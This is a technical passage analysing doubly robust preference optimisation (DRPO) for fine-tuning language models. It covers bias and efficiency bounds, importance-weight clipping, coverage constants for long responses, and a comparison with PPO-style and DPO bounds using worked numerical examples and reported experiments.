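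Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which π_ref gives equally often. Annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the target policy always gives A. Half of the π_ref responses it is compared with are also A, which it beats with probability 0.5, and half are B. Its true win rate against π_ref is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Now suppose the preference model puts A's chance against B at 60% and the reference estimate puts A's probability at 0.4. The direct estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. The importance-weighted estimate uses a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 for A instead of the correct weight of 2, so it is 25% too high, at 0.8125. The doubly robust estimate adds a correction to the direct estimate. Only pairs with one A and one B contribute to the correction, because two identical responses have equal weights. In those pairs, A wins 20 percentage points more often than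 ĝ predicts, and multiplying this difference by half the weight gives 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. These pairs make up half the data, so the correction is 0.125 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.55 + 0.125 = 0.675.

| A's predicted chance against B | A's estimated probability under π_ref | Direct | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.8125 | 0.675 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.8125 | 0.65 |
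| 60% | 0.5 (correct) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.625 | 0.80 |

These are the averages the estimators approach with unlimited data. The doubly robust estimate is exact in the second and third rows, where one input is right.

### Why the remaining bias is a product

The bias of the direct estimator is the average of ĝ − g* over responses y from π and opponents y' from π_ref. The correction has to remove it.

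1. Given a recorded pair, z averages to g*(x,y₁,y₂), so the residual averages to (g* − ĝ)(x,y₁,y₂).
2. If ĝ also turns into 1 − ĝ when the responses swap places, the residual changes sign with the order of the pair. The two halves of the correction then have the same average, and together they average to E[ w(y) · (g* − ĝ)(x,y,y') ], with both responses from π_ref.
3. Since π_ref(y|x) · w(y) = π(y|x) · π_ref(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), we can rewrite this as an average over y from π, with the weight π_ref/π̂_ref in place of w.

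Adding the direct estimator's bias gives

bias = E[ (1 − π_ref(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x)) · (ĝ − g*)(x,y,y') ], with y from π and y' from π_ref.

The first factor is zero if the reference estimate is correct, and the second is zero if the preference model is correct. In the example, the first factor is 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. The second averages −0.10, since ĝ is 0.2 too low against B and correct against A. Their product, 0.025, is the bias.

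The errors multiply response by response, so a reference estimate that is wrong only where ĝ is right does no harm. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most

C · ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g*‖,

where the coverage constant C now limits the ratio of π to π̂_ref as well as to π_ref, and ‖·‖ is again the root-mean-square value over the recorded responses.

The product of two errors is smaller than either one only if both are below 1 in magnitude. Preference errors meet this condition because they are differences between probabilities, but the reference factor 1 − π_ref/π̂_ref has no lower limit. In the last row of the table, π̂_ref assigns A a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the factor is −1.5 and the corrected estimate of 0.80 is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.55. The correction reduces the bias here only if π̂_ref assigns A more than half its true probability.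 Overestimating π_ref is safer because the factor then stays between 0 and 1.

Step 2 matters for preference models that favour whichever response comes first. If ĝ overestimates the probability that the first response is preferred by 5 percentage points in either order, the estimator above is off by 0.05 even when π̂_ref is exact. Xu and colleagues' algorithm removes this bias by including every pair in both orders.

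The derivation also treats ĝ and π̂_ref as fixed before the n comparisons are collected, since Xu and colleagues assume that both come from outside the sample. A developer without outside models can get the same independence by fitting ĝ and π̂_ref on one part of the data and evaluating the policy on another.

### Accuracy and efficiency

For a fixed policy, the error theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate as

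V/n + O( ‖ĝ − g*‖/n ) + O( ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖/n ) + O( ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖² · ‖ĝ − g*‖² ).

V/n is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without assuming a particular form for g* or π_ref. The next two terms are extra variance from using imperfect inputs, and they disappear as n grows. The last term is the squared bias, which more comparisons do not reduce if the inputs stay fixed.

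In the two-response example with both inputs correct, the variance per comparison is 0.091 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.228 for the importance-weighted one, so the doubly robust estimator needs only 40% as many comparisons for the same precision. This is because it applies the large importance weights only to the part of each outcome that ĝ did not predict, while importance weighting applies them to the whole outcome.

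The efficiency bound, which Xu and colleagues call the smallest possible error, applies only when the analyst does not already know g*. With a perfect preference model, the direct estimator has a variance of 0.011 per comparison in the same example, an eighth of the bound, because it does not use the noisy labels. The correction protects against a wrong preference model but increases the variance when the model is right. An analyst who knows that the Bradley-Terry model holds can also generally achieve a variance below the bound, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the efficient estimator for that case.

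The doubly robust estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the product of the errors in ĝ and π̂_ref shrinks faster than 1/√n. Neither error has to shrink that fast on its own. If both fall like n^(−0.3), for example, each is 0.063 at n = 10,000, and their product is 0.004, below the 1/√n of 0.01. This allows the use of neural networks, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than those of a model with a few parameters. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reaches an efficiency bound in a related problem, estimating how one language model compares with another on a given kind of question. It also requires only a moderate convergence rate for its preference scores.

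### From an estimated win rate to a policy

To train a policy, Xu and colleagues maximise the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty:

Ŵ(π) − β · E[KL(π‖π̂_ref)],

over a policy class Π. They call the method doubly robust preference optimisation, or DRPO. Its preference gap is the highest true win rate of any policy in Π minus the true win rate of the learned policy π̂. Their regret theorem, which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, states that

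preference gap = O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g*‖ ),

where v is again the VC index of the class.

The proof follows the one for their PPO-style bound, but replaces the reward and sampling errors with the largest error of Ŵ over the class. That error consists of sampling noise, which gives the two terms with v, and bias, which gives the product term.

The theorem again omits C, but the appendix multiplies both the sampling terms and the product by C, because importance weights can be that large. With C = 10 and v = 100, reducing the term C√(v log C/n) to 0.05 takes about 9 million comparisons, ignoring the unknown constant.

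If preferences contain cycles, winning often against π_ref may not be a sensible goal. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and π_ref gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The policy that always gives B has the highest win rate against π_ref, 71%. But a policy that always gives A would beat the always-B policy 80% of the time, even though it wins only 29% of the time against π_ref. Other methods instead solve a two-player game to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

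### From a win rate to true reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model we can convert the preference gap into the unregularised gap. On each prompt, draw y* from the reward-maximising policy π_best, y from π̂ and y' from π_ref. By the mean value theorem,

σ(r*(x,y*) − r*(x,y')) − σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')) = σ'(ξ) · ( r*(x,y*) − r*(x,y) )

for some ξ between the two reward differences. If rewards have range B, then σ'(ξ) is at least σ'(B). As long as y* is at least as good as y in every draw, averaging gives

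unregularised gap ≤ preference gap / σ'(B).

This is the same exponential factor that appears when estimating rewards from comparisons. Going from reward error to preference error costs nothing, because the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4. If ĝ comes from a fitted reward r̂, then ‖ĝ − g*‖ is at most 0.35 times the root-mean-square reward error, even if r̂ is far off in its level on each prompt. Putting the pieces together gives the suboptimality bound of Xu and colleagues:

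unregularised gap = O( β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖r̂ − r*‖ ).

The condition on y* holds if π_best gives only the best responses to each prompt, but it can fail if π_best is the best policy in a restricted class. Suppose π_ref nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and the class contains two policies. One always gives a response with reward 2. The other gives a response with reward 6 half the time and one with reward 0 otherwise. The first has a win rate of 88% against π_ref and the second 75%, but the second has the higher expected reward, 3 against 2. Maximising the win rate therefore selects the first policy, which has a preference gap of zero but a reward gap of 1.

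Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the class contains the policy with the highest expected reward among all possible policies. As in their PPO-style bound, the coverage assumption then requires π_ref to give the best responses to each prompt a total probability of at least 1/C.

### Long responses

This requirement is hard to meet for long text. If π_ref gives each token of a 100-token answer probability 1/2, the whole answer has probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30). If that is the only optimal answer, C is at least 10^30, and a bound with a factor of C is useless.

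C can be smaller when answers tie for best. If each of the 100 choices is between two equally good words, all possible answers tie for best and π_ref always gives one of them. If only ten of the choices affect quality, the best answers have a total probability of about 1 in 1,000, so C could be as low as 1,000. The assumption is therefore plausible only if most wording makes no difference to the reward.

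A developer could keep C small by restricting the class to policies close to π_ref. The theorem on the preference gap would still apply, because it compares π̂ with the best policy in the class, but the theorem on true reward would not, because the class would no longer contain π_best.

Importance weights have a similar problem even for policies that differ only moderately from π_ref. The weight of a response is the product of its token-by-token ratios, so if a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight is about 14,000. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with response length. Multiplying fewer ratios reduces the variance, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that using only each token's own ratio introduces bias, because it ignores how the policy changes the text before that token. As a compromise,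 the paper multiplies only the ratios up to each token.

Errors in the reference estimate also compound across tokens. If π̂_ref has a typical relative error of 10% on each token, independently of the others, the typical relative error on the whole response is 1.3 for 100 tokens and 12 for 500. Both factors are above 1, so multiplying the preference model's error by them does not reduce it, even though the estimate of π_ref looks accurate on each token.

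In a finite dataset, the correction may vanish. Importance weights average 1 under π_ref, but a few rare responses with enormous weights can account for nearly all of that average. If the data contains none of those responses, every observed weight is close to zero, and so is the correction. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation with 1,000 labelled samples and a deliberately wrong predictor. When the two distributions barely overlapped, almost all the weights were near zero and the correction was negligible.

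Their alternative uses vectors that capture the meaning of each prompt and response, instead of response probabilities. It weights the labelled samples so that their vectors match those of the target model's responses as closely as possible. Answers that say the same thing in different words have similar vectors, so the labelled samples overlap much more with the target model's responses than they do when compared as token sequences. The weighted residuals again correct a predictor's average. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth if either the weighted distribution or the predictor does. The method evaluates a policy but does not train one. Its labels are scores for single responses, so it would need adapting for pairwise comparisons.

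### The DRPO algorithm

DRPO cannot average over every response the policy might give, so at each update it samples two or three new responses to each prompt from the current policy. The preference model estimates the probability that each new response is preferred to a recorded one, and the update raises the new response's log-probability in proportion to that estimate.

The correction uses the recorded pairs. It changes the log-probability of a recorded response in proportion to its importance weight times the residual z − ĝ. If a response won when ĝ gave it a 30% chance of winning, the residual is 0.7 and the response becomes more likely. If ĝ gave it a 99% chance, the win has almost no effect.

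To control the variance, Xu and colleagues clip the weights to lie between 0.04 and 2.5, a range they describe as fairly casual. The estimate is still unbiased if ĝ is right, because the residuals then average to zero whatever the weights. But if ĝ is wrong, knowing π_ref exactly no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. For example, if π_ref gave A only 10% of the time, the correct weight for a policy that always gives A is 10. With that weight clipped to 2.5, the correction removes only about a quarter of the preference model's error.

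The upper limit is very low for long responses, since a policy reaches a weight of 2.5 by making each of 100 tokens just 0.9% more likely. The lower limit keeps the weight at 0.04 for a recorded response that the policy has almost stopped giving, when the weight should be near zero. The correction therefore keeps pushing the policy slightly towards surprising winners and away from surprising losers, wherever the policy has moved. This may well be useful in training, but the estimator is no longer the one in the theorems.

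DRPO's KL penalty also differs from the one in the theory. For each sampled response, DRPO uses π̂_ref/π − 1 − log(π̂_ref/π), whose average under π is KL(π‖π̂_ref). But the algorithm differentiates this expression with the samples held fixed, so the average gradient is that of KL(π̂_ref‖π).

### Experiments with DRPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on the reviews, used it as π_ref to complete five-word openings, and generated preference labels from a sentiment classifier through the Bradley-Terry formula. The target was a policy trained with DPO on these labels, whose true win rate against π_ref was 0.681. They estimated this win rate using every combination of correct and incorrect versions of the preference model and the reference policy. The incorrect preference model gave random probabilities between 0 and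 1, and the incorrect reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error was much smaller with one correct input than with none, and smallest with both correct.

A repeat of the test used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error reported in the paper.

| Inputs | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
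|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

When the reference policy and the preference model are both correct, the error falls as 1/√n, as the theorem predicts. The error also keeps falling when only the reference policy is wrong. When only the preference model is wrong, however, it levels off at 0.129, although in theory it should go to zero.

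Clipping is the likely reason. This test capped the weights at 100 when π_ref was correct, and a policy trained with DPO can easily make its usual responses more than 100 times as likely as before. A random preference model gives an average direct estimate of 0.5, which is 0.181 too low. If the remaining error of 0.129 is mostly bias, as the plateau suggests, the correction removed only about 30% of the error. The larger model's results therefore support double robustness when the preference model is correct, but show that it is limited in practice when only π_ref is correct.

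For training, Xu and colleagues used two standard tasks. The first was TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, with a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters. The available reference model had learned from a filtered subset of the data, so it was probably a poor match for the policy behind the comparisons. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two summaries was better. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model clearly beat both PPO and DPO, and it also beat seven variants of DPO:

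| Variant of DPO | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

All seven figures are multiples of half a percent, which suggests that each comes from 200 comparisons. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the lead over ORPO is only about two standard errors.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of doubt. It was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if both were clear, so part of the advantage may come from length. In a sample judgement printed in the paper, it also praised the winning summary for capturing the main issue, even though that summary says the writer's boyfriend emailed some private pictures and the post says a friend did.

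The second task was helpful dialogue, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Anthropic comparisons (HH), whose labels probably don't follow the Bradley-Terry model well. DRPO did best with a preference model that allows cyclic preferences. With a Bradley-Terry model, it beat PPO 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, DRPO performed about as well as DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

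The 57% is informative because DRPO and PPO used the same reward model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. DRPO also maximises a win probability, which cannot exceed 1, while PPO maximises a reward with no upper limit. That difference alone could keep DRPO from repeating high-reward tokens, as Xu and colleagues saw PPO do when the reward model had trained for too long. Testing DRPO without the correction would separate the two effects.

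Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared estimators with and without a doubly robust correction, although for evaluating policies rather than training them. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, with GPT-5 as the source of true scores. The direct estimator, a cheaper judge calibrated on a small set of true scores, ranked pairs of policies correctly 94.4% of the time. Adding the correction gave 94.1%, so it did not improve the ranking, although they had expected it to. Importance weighting alone ranked 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, even with stabilised weights.

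Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage. Stabilising the weights had raised the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, from under 1% of the data to over 80%. But making the weights more even cannot make up for responses that are missing from the data. They prove that if the target policy's responses fall in some region 90% of the time and the logging policy's only 1% of the time, the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is at least 9 times the usual σ/√n, where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the scores in that region.

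They also found that recomputed response probabilities can be unreliable. For a copy of the logging policy, every weight should have been exactly 1, but the recomputed probabilities varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26%. π̂_ref can therefore be wrong even when a developer knows which model wrote the responses.

### Dropping the logistic curve

DRPO allows any preference function, but its guarantee on true reward still requires the Bradley-Terry model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps Bradley-Terry's assumption that preferences depend on a difference in reward, but replaces the logistic curve with an unknown increasing function.

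For a KL penalty, the optimal policy's log-ratios log(π/π_ref) equal the true rewards divided by β, up to a shift on each prompt. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is therefore some increasing function of

log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ).

DPO multiplies the difference between two responses' log-ratios by β and applies σ to get a preference probability. Kallus instead uses the data to estimate both the policy and the function that maps this difference to a probability. The relative sizes of reward differences can still be identified from comparisons. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two reward differences must be equal, whatever the function. But the overall scale cannot be identified, since doubling all the rewards and stretching the function to match leaves every preference probability unchanged. The developer therefore sets a limit on the KL divergence instead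 of choosing β, and Kallus scales the learned log-ratios to meet it.

He proposes three ways to fit the policy. The first finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. This converges to the right policy, but the likelihood can be rough and difficult to optimise. The second estimates the curve by ordinary regression and uses an objective for which errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, much as in DRPO, where the errors are multiplied together. The third uses only how a policy ranks the pairs.

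Kallus proves that the error in the policy's probabilities is at most a constant times the error in its log-ratios. But the proof requires π_ref to give each response it can produce a probability of at least ε, which again makes the guarantee weak for long text. Unlike DRPO, the method has no protection against a wrong π_ref, because every log-ratio depends on π_ref.

Research outside language-model training has also relaxed this assumption, for comparisons between a fixed set of competitors. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) learns the curve instead of assuming it is logistic, using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), a Bradley-Terry fit usually had less bias than a flexible one when the noise was logistic. When the noise was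 normally distributed, the Bradley-Terry fit had a bias of more than 0.16 in one competitor's strength, while the flexible fit's bias was close to zero.

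## The three bounds compared on equal assumptions

Xu and colleagues bound the unregularised gap for PPO-style, DPO-style and doubly robust methods in a single theorem. They conclude that their method, DRPO, generally has the smallest bound. But the theorem uses different assumptions for each method and omits constants that also differ.

The table restores those constants from the proofs. Here e_r is the root-mean-square reward error ‖r̂ − r*‖, and e_ref is the reference error ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖. As before, v is the complexity of the policy class, C is the coverage constant and c is the margin of the best response. For DPO, ε is the lowest probability that π_ref or π̂_ref assigns to any response.

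| | PPO-style | DPO-style | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap measured | Unregularised | Unregularised | Unregularised |
| What n counts | Prompts | Comparisons | Comparisons |
| Reward or preference model | From outside | None | From outside |
| Policy class contains | π_best | A policy that implies r* | π_best |
| Coverage | π/π_ref at most C | Every response has probability at least ε | π/π_ref and π/π̂_ref at most C |
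| Reward margin | Not needed | At least c | Not needed |
| Penalty term | β log C | exp(−c/β)/ε | β log C |
| Main sampling term | √(v/n) | √(v/n)/(βε) | C√(v log C/n) |
| Reward error | √C · e_r | Absent | C · e_ref · e_r |
| Reference error | Absent | e_ref/ε | Same product |

All three bounds assume Bradley-Terry preferences and bounded rewards.

### The case for the doubly robust bound

Suppose both errors fall like n^(−1/4), a plausible rate for neural networks, and n is 10,000. Each error is then 0.1. Ignoring the coverage constants, the error term is 0.1 for PPO-style methods and DPO, and 0.01 for DRPO. Reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data for DRPO and 10,000 times as much for the other two.

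Xu and colleagues make the same argument for any rate n^(−a) with a between 0 and 1/2. The advantage in rate disappears at a = 1/2, the usual exponent for a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters. None of the three error terms is then of larger order than the sampling term √(v/n).

### Restoring the coverage constants

DRPO's error term is C · e_ref · e_r and that of PPO-style methods is √C · e_r. The first is smaller only if

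e_ref < 1/√C.

At C = 100, the break-even reference error is 0.1, exactly the error in the example. The next table uses v = 100.

| Term at n = 10,000 | PPO-style, no constants | DRPO, no constants | PPO-style, C = 100 | DRPO, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the inputs | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Main sampling term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so neither bound with C = 100 tells us anything.

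The sampling term is larger than it needs to be. Xu and colleagues bound the variance of one observation by a multiple of C in the proof for evaluating a fixed policy, but they use C² in the proof for training a policy. If π̂_ref assigns every response at least half its true probability, a multiple of C is also enough for training, and the main term becomes √(C v log C/n). Reducing this term to 0.1 then takes about 4.6 million comparisons instead of 460 million. PPO-style methods need 10,000 prompts, not counting the comparisons used to train the reward model.

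DRPO's bound also doesn't show the factor of 1/σ'(B) that comes from converting a win rate into true reward, where B is the range of the rewards. If we include this factor and the smaller one from converting a reward error into a preference error, the break-even point at C = 100 falls from 0.1 to 0.056 for B = 1 and to 0.002 for B = 5.

The threshold 1/√C comes from knowing only the average reference error. A response with probability p under π_ref contributes p times its squared relative error to e_ref². On a single prompt, if e_ref is below 1/√C, every response with probability at least 1/C therefore has a relative error below 1. If π̂_ref is off by 10% on every response, DRPO's correction removes about 90% of the preference model's error, regardless of C.

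### The same coverage assumption for DPO

DPO's bound looks far worse than the others partly because of its stronger assumptions. The previous analysis of DPO replaced the reward margin with the classical decomposition, which multiplied the reference error by β. If we also replace the minimum probability ε with the coverage constant C, each policy's reward error is at most √C times the error on the data. With DRPO's sharper sampling term, the three bounds become:

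| | PPO-style | DPO-style | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | β log C | β log C | β log C |
| Sampling | √(v/n) | √(C v/n) | √(C v log C/n) |
| Errors in the inputs | √C · e_r | β√C · e_ref | C · e_ref · e_r |

DPO still needs a policy class that can imply the true reward, and implied rewards must be bounded.

Suppose that π_ref is known exactly and the PPO-style reward is a maximum-likelihood fit to the same n comparisons, from a class of complexity v. The reward's error e_r is then of order √(v/n). All three methods have a bound of order β log C + √(C v/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the slope of the preference curve. DRPO's bound has a slope factor of 1/σ'(B), while a maximum-likelihood fit gives only the square root of that factor. At B = 5, the two factors are about 150 and 12.

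### Other differences between the bounds

DPO's penalty term is exponential because its bound assumes a reward margin, and the same assumption would reduce the penalty term for the other methods. Without it, the PPO-style penalty term is 0.23 when c = 0.5, C = 100 and β = 0.05. With it, the term is at most C · exp(−c/β), or 0.0045. But the proof then has to compare π̂ with π*_β, and the reward error contributes √C · e_r/(2β), provided C also covers the policies between them. The overall bound improves if e_r is 0.001 but worsens if e_r is 0.01.

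The same β also constrains the policy more in DRPO than in a PPO-style method. DRPO weighs the KL divergence against a win probability rather than a reward, and for rewards between 0 and 1, a difference in win probability is only 20% to 25% of the difference in reward. DRPO at β = 0.02 therefore constrains the policy about as much as a PPO-style method at β between 0.08 and 0.10.

The reference errors are also on different scales. In the earlier DPO example, π̂_ref gave one of two equally likely responses a probability of 10% instead of 50%. That error is 2.9 in DPO's norm but only 0.8 in DRPO's. DPO's norm counts a probability five times too low as an error of 4, while DRPO's bound accounts for the underestimate through C, which rises from 2 to 10 for a policy that always gives that response.

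The PPO-style bound uses the difference r̂ − r*, so adding a constant to all the estimated rewards for a prompt can raise e_r without changing the policy. DRPO's original bound uses errors in preference probabilities, which these shifts don't affect. A fair comparison therefore first subtracts the average of r̂ − r* on each prompt.

The comparison also depends on which gap is bounded. At a fixed β, the regularised gap of a PPO-style method is at most C · e_r²/(2β), if the data cover the policies between π*_β and π̂. With e_r = n^(−1/4), this bound falls like n^(−1/2), the same rate as the product term in DRPO's bound.

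DRPO benefits from the same effect. It estimates the win rate by averaging one score per response. With unlimited comparisons, the error in each score is the product of the relative reference error and the preference model's average error on that response. If the policy class is unrestricted, the loss in penalised win rate is quadratic in this product. However, that penalty is measured from the estimate π̂_ref. When the penalty is measured from the true π_ref, a small error in the reference estimate adds a loss of about β · e_ref²/2, even if the preference model is perfect. DRPO is therefore not doubly robust for the regularised gap at a fixed β.

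### What upper bounds leave open

Two methods with equal bounds can perform very differently. In the earlier example, π_ref gave a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The reward model overrated the bad answer, and the PPO-style policy lost 0.50 at β = 0.01. Suppose DRPO uses the same reward model and a π̂_ref that gives the bad answer 2% of the time. Then e_ref is 0.1, C is 100, and both error terms are about 0.6. But with unlimited data and no clipping of the importance weights, DRPO gives the bad answer only about 0.01% of the time.

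The ranking can also be reversed. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.5 and 0, and π_ref gives them equally often. The reward model estimates the difference as 1, and π̂_ref assigns the better response a probability of only 10%. A PPO-style method still scores the better response higher and loses almost nothing at β = 0.01. DRPO overcorrects, scoring the better response 0.34 and the worse one 0.41, so its policy nearly always gives the worse response. DPO with the same π̂_ref would favour the better one.

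Proving that DRPO is better in general would require a lower bound on the loss of the other methods. Xu and colleagues offer three arguments that their bounds for those methods are tight.

- They match their sampling terms to the lower bounds of Nika and colleagues. For PPO-style methods, though, the √(v/n) of Xu and colleagues comes from sampling prompts, while the √(d_R/n) of Nika and colleagues comes from fitting the reward. For DPO the formulas differ: at β = √(v/n), the term √(v/n)/β equals 1 for every n, but d_P/(βn) shrinks if d_P = v.
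- They argue that the PPO-style loss can be proportional to the reward error, for example with linear rewards and Gaussian prompts. This is true in the worst case, as the 99%-to-1% example shows, but not in every such setting. Suppose the prompt is a standard Gaussian vector x, the two responses have rewards θ*·x and −θ*·x, and there is no KL penalty. If θ̂ points 0.1 radians away from θ*, the policy loses 0.5% of the best expected reward. At 0.2 radians it loses 2%, so the loss is quadratic.
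- They argue that a constant reference error gives DPO a loss that never vanishes. That can happen at a fixed β, but under the assumptions of the second comparison table the effect disappears as β shrinks.

The other lower bounds apply to every method, so they show how hard a problem is but not which method handles it best. The closest matches are for numerical rewards. Besides the offline bounds in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Liu proves matching bounds for many-step problems with known rewards. Up to logarithms, the number of samples needed is of order

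K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β}).

Here ε is the target regularised gap, K is the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective number of steps. The bound doesn't depend on π_ref, because the learner samples every pair equally often.

Zhao and colleagues and Zhao, Ji and colleagues both give lower bounds for learning from comparisons, but neither lower bound matches the corresponding upper bound in its dependence on coverage. For online learning, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports a matching lower bound for its own upper bound, which applies to numerical rewards. Its table shows no matching lower bounds for the two preference-based methods it includes, from Xiong and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues.

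None of these results takes e_r and e_ref as given and asks how well any method could do with inputs of that quality.

### When the tuned model wrote the responses

If the developer generated the comparisons with the model they are now tuning, π_ref is known and e_ref is zero, apart from numerical errors in recomputing probabilities. The bounds for DPO and DRPO then contain only penalty and sampling terms, while the bound for a PPO-style method with an outside reward model still includes reward error.

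With C = 10, v = 100, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million comparisons, the sampling term is 0.03 for DPO and 0.05 for DRPO, or about 0.24 for DRPO if we include the slope factor. An outside reward model with an error of 0.05 adds 0.16 to the PPO-style bound. A reward model fitted to the same million comparisons adds about 0.03.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the classes are rich enough, DRPO doesn't have the smallest of the three bounds. Its advantage is protection against a wrong preference model. The win-rate bound holds even if preferences contain cycles, provided the importance weights are not clipped.

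### When the responses came from unknown or mixed models

A mixture of known models need not be a problem. Suppose each response in a pair comes from one of four models, chosen independently and with equal probability. Then π_ref is the average of the four models' probabilities, which the developer can compute. If a policy gives every response at most 10 times the probability that one of those models gives it, the policy's ratio to π_ref is at most 40.

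DRPO's correction can fail if the two responses in a pair always come from different models. Suppose one model always gives A, the other always gives B, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. A policy that always gives A has a true win rate of 0.65 against the even mixture. If the preference model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, the doubly robust estimate is 0.75, even though the mixture probabilities are right. The estimate is too high because every recorded pair compares A with B, whereas independent sampling would produce such pairs only half the time. A correct preference model would still give 0.65.

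If the source is unknown, the developer has to estimate π_ref. With the earlier error of 10% on each token, e_ref is 1.3 for a 100-token response. C is at least 1, so e_ref is always larger than 1/√C, which makes DRPO's error term larger than the PPO-style one. PPO-style methods don't use the probabilities of the recorded responses, so their bound has no reference error. But the developer cannot check C without knowing the source.

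DPO's bound is less sensitive to length than e_ref is, because its proof first bounds the implied reward error using β log(π̂_ref/π_ref). The typical size of that logarithm grows from about 1.0 at 100 tokens to 2.2 at 500, while the relative error grows from 1.3 to 12. At β = 0.01 and C = 10, the reference error adds about 0.03 to DPO's bound at 100 tokens and 0.07 at 500.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a poor reference model contributed to DPO's weak results on TL;DR. At a fixed β, both versions of DPO's bound are consistent with this explanation, but only the version with equal assumptions predicts that a smaller β would reduce the harm. Retraining DPO at several values of β with the same reference model would help to test this prediction, although changing β also changes how far the policy can move from the data.

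### When a strong reward model already exists

Suppose a developer has a reward model trained elsewhere, with e_r = 0.02 on the responses of π_ref, and C = 100. The PPO-style error term is 0.2, and the method needs prompts but no new comparisons. With e_ref = 0.05, DRPO's error term is 0.1, which is 0.1 lower. But with v = 100, DRPO needs about 4.6 million comparisons just to bring the sharper sampling term down to 0.1. With only a few thousand comparisons, the PPO-style method has the smaller bound.

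DPO does not use the reward model directly. The developer could label new pairs with the reward model rather than with annotators, but DPO would then learn r̂ instead of r*, and the bound would again include the √C · e_r term.

An e_r of 0.02 has to hold on responses from π_ref. High accuracy on another model's responses doesn't guarantee this, so the developer would need to check the reward model on some comparisons between responses from π_ref.

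## Reward models that stay wrong however much data there is

The fast and slow rates assume that the reward class contains r*, or that some policy in the policy class implies it. If neither holds, more comparisons remove only the part of the reward error that comes from sampling. The suboptimality caused by the remaining error depends on which responses the reward model scores wrongly and how far the policy moves towards them.

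### Approximation error

Nika and colleagues write ε_app for the largest difference, over all prompts and responses, between r* and the closest linear reward. With unlimited data, their bound for a PPO-style method becomes

unregularised gap ≤ β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)] + 2ε_app.

The factor of 2 comes from the classical decomposition, because r̂ can be too low by ε_app on the best policy's responses and too high by ε_app on the learned policy's. At a fixed β, the regularised gap can be much smaller. If |Δ| is at most ε_app everywhere, the range of Δ is at most 2ε_app, and the quadratic bound limits the gap to ε_app²/(2β). For ε_app = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0125, compared with 2ε_app = 0.1.

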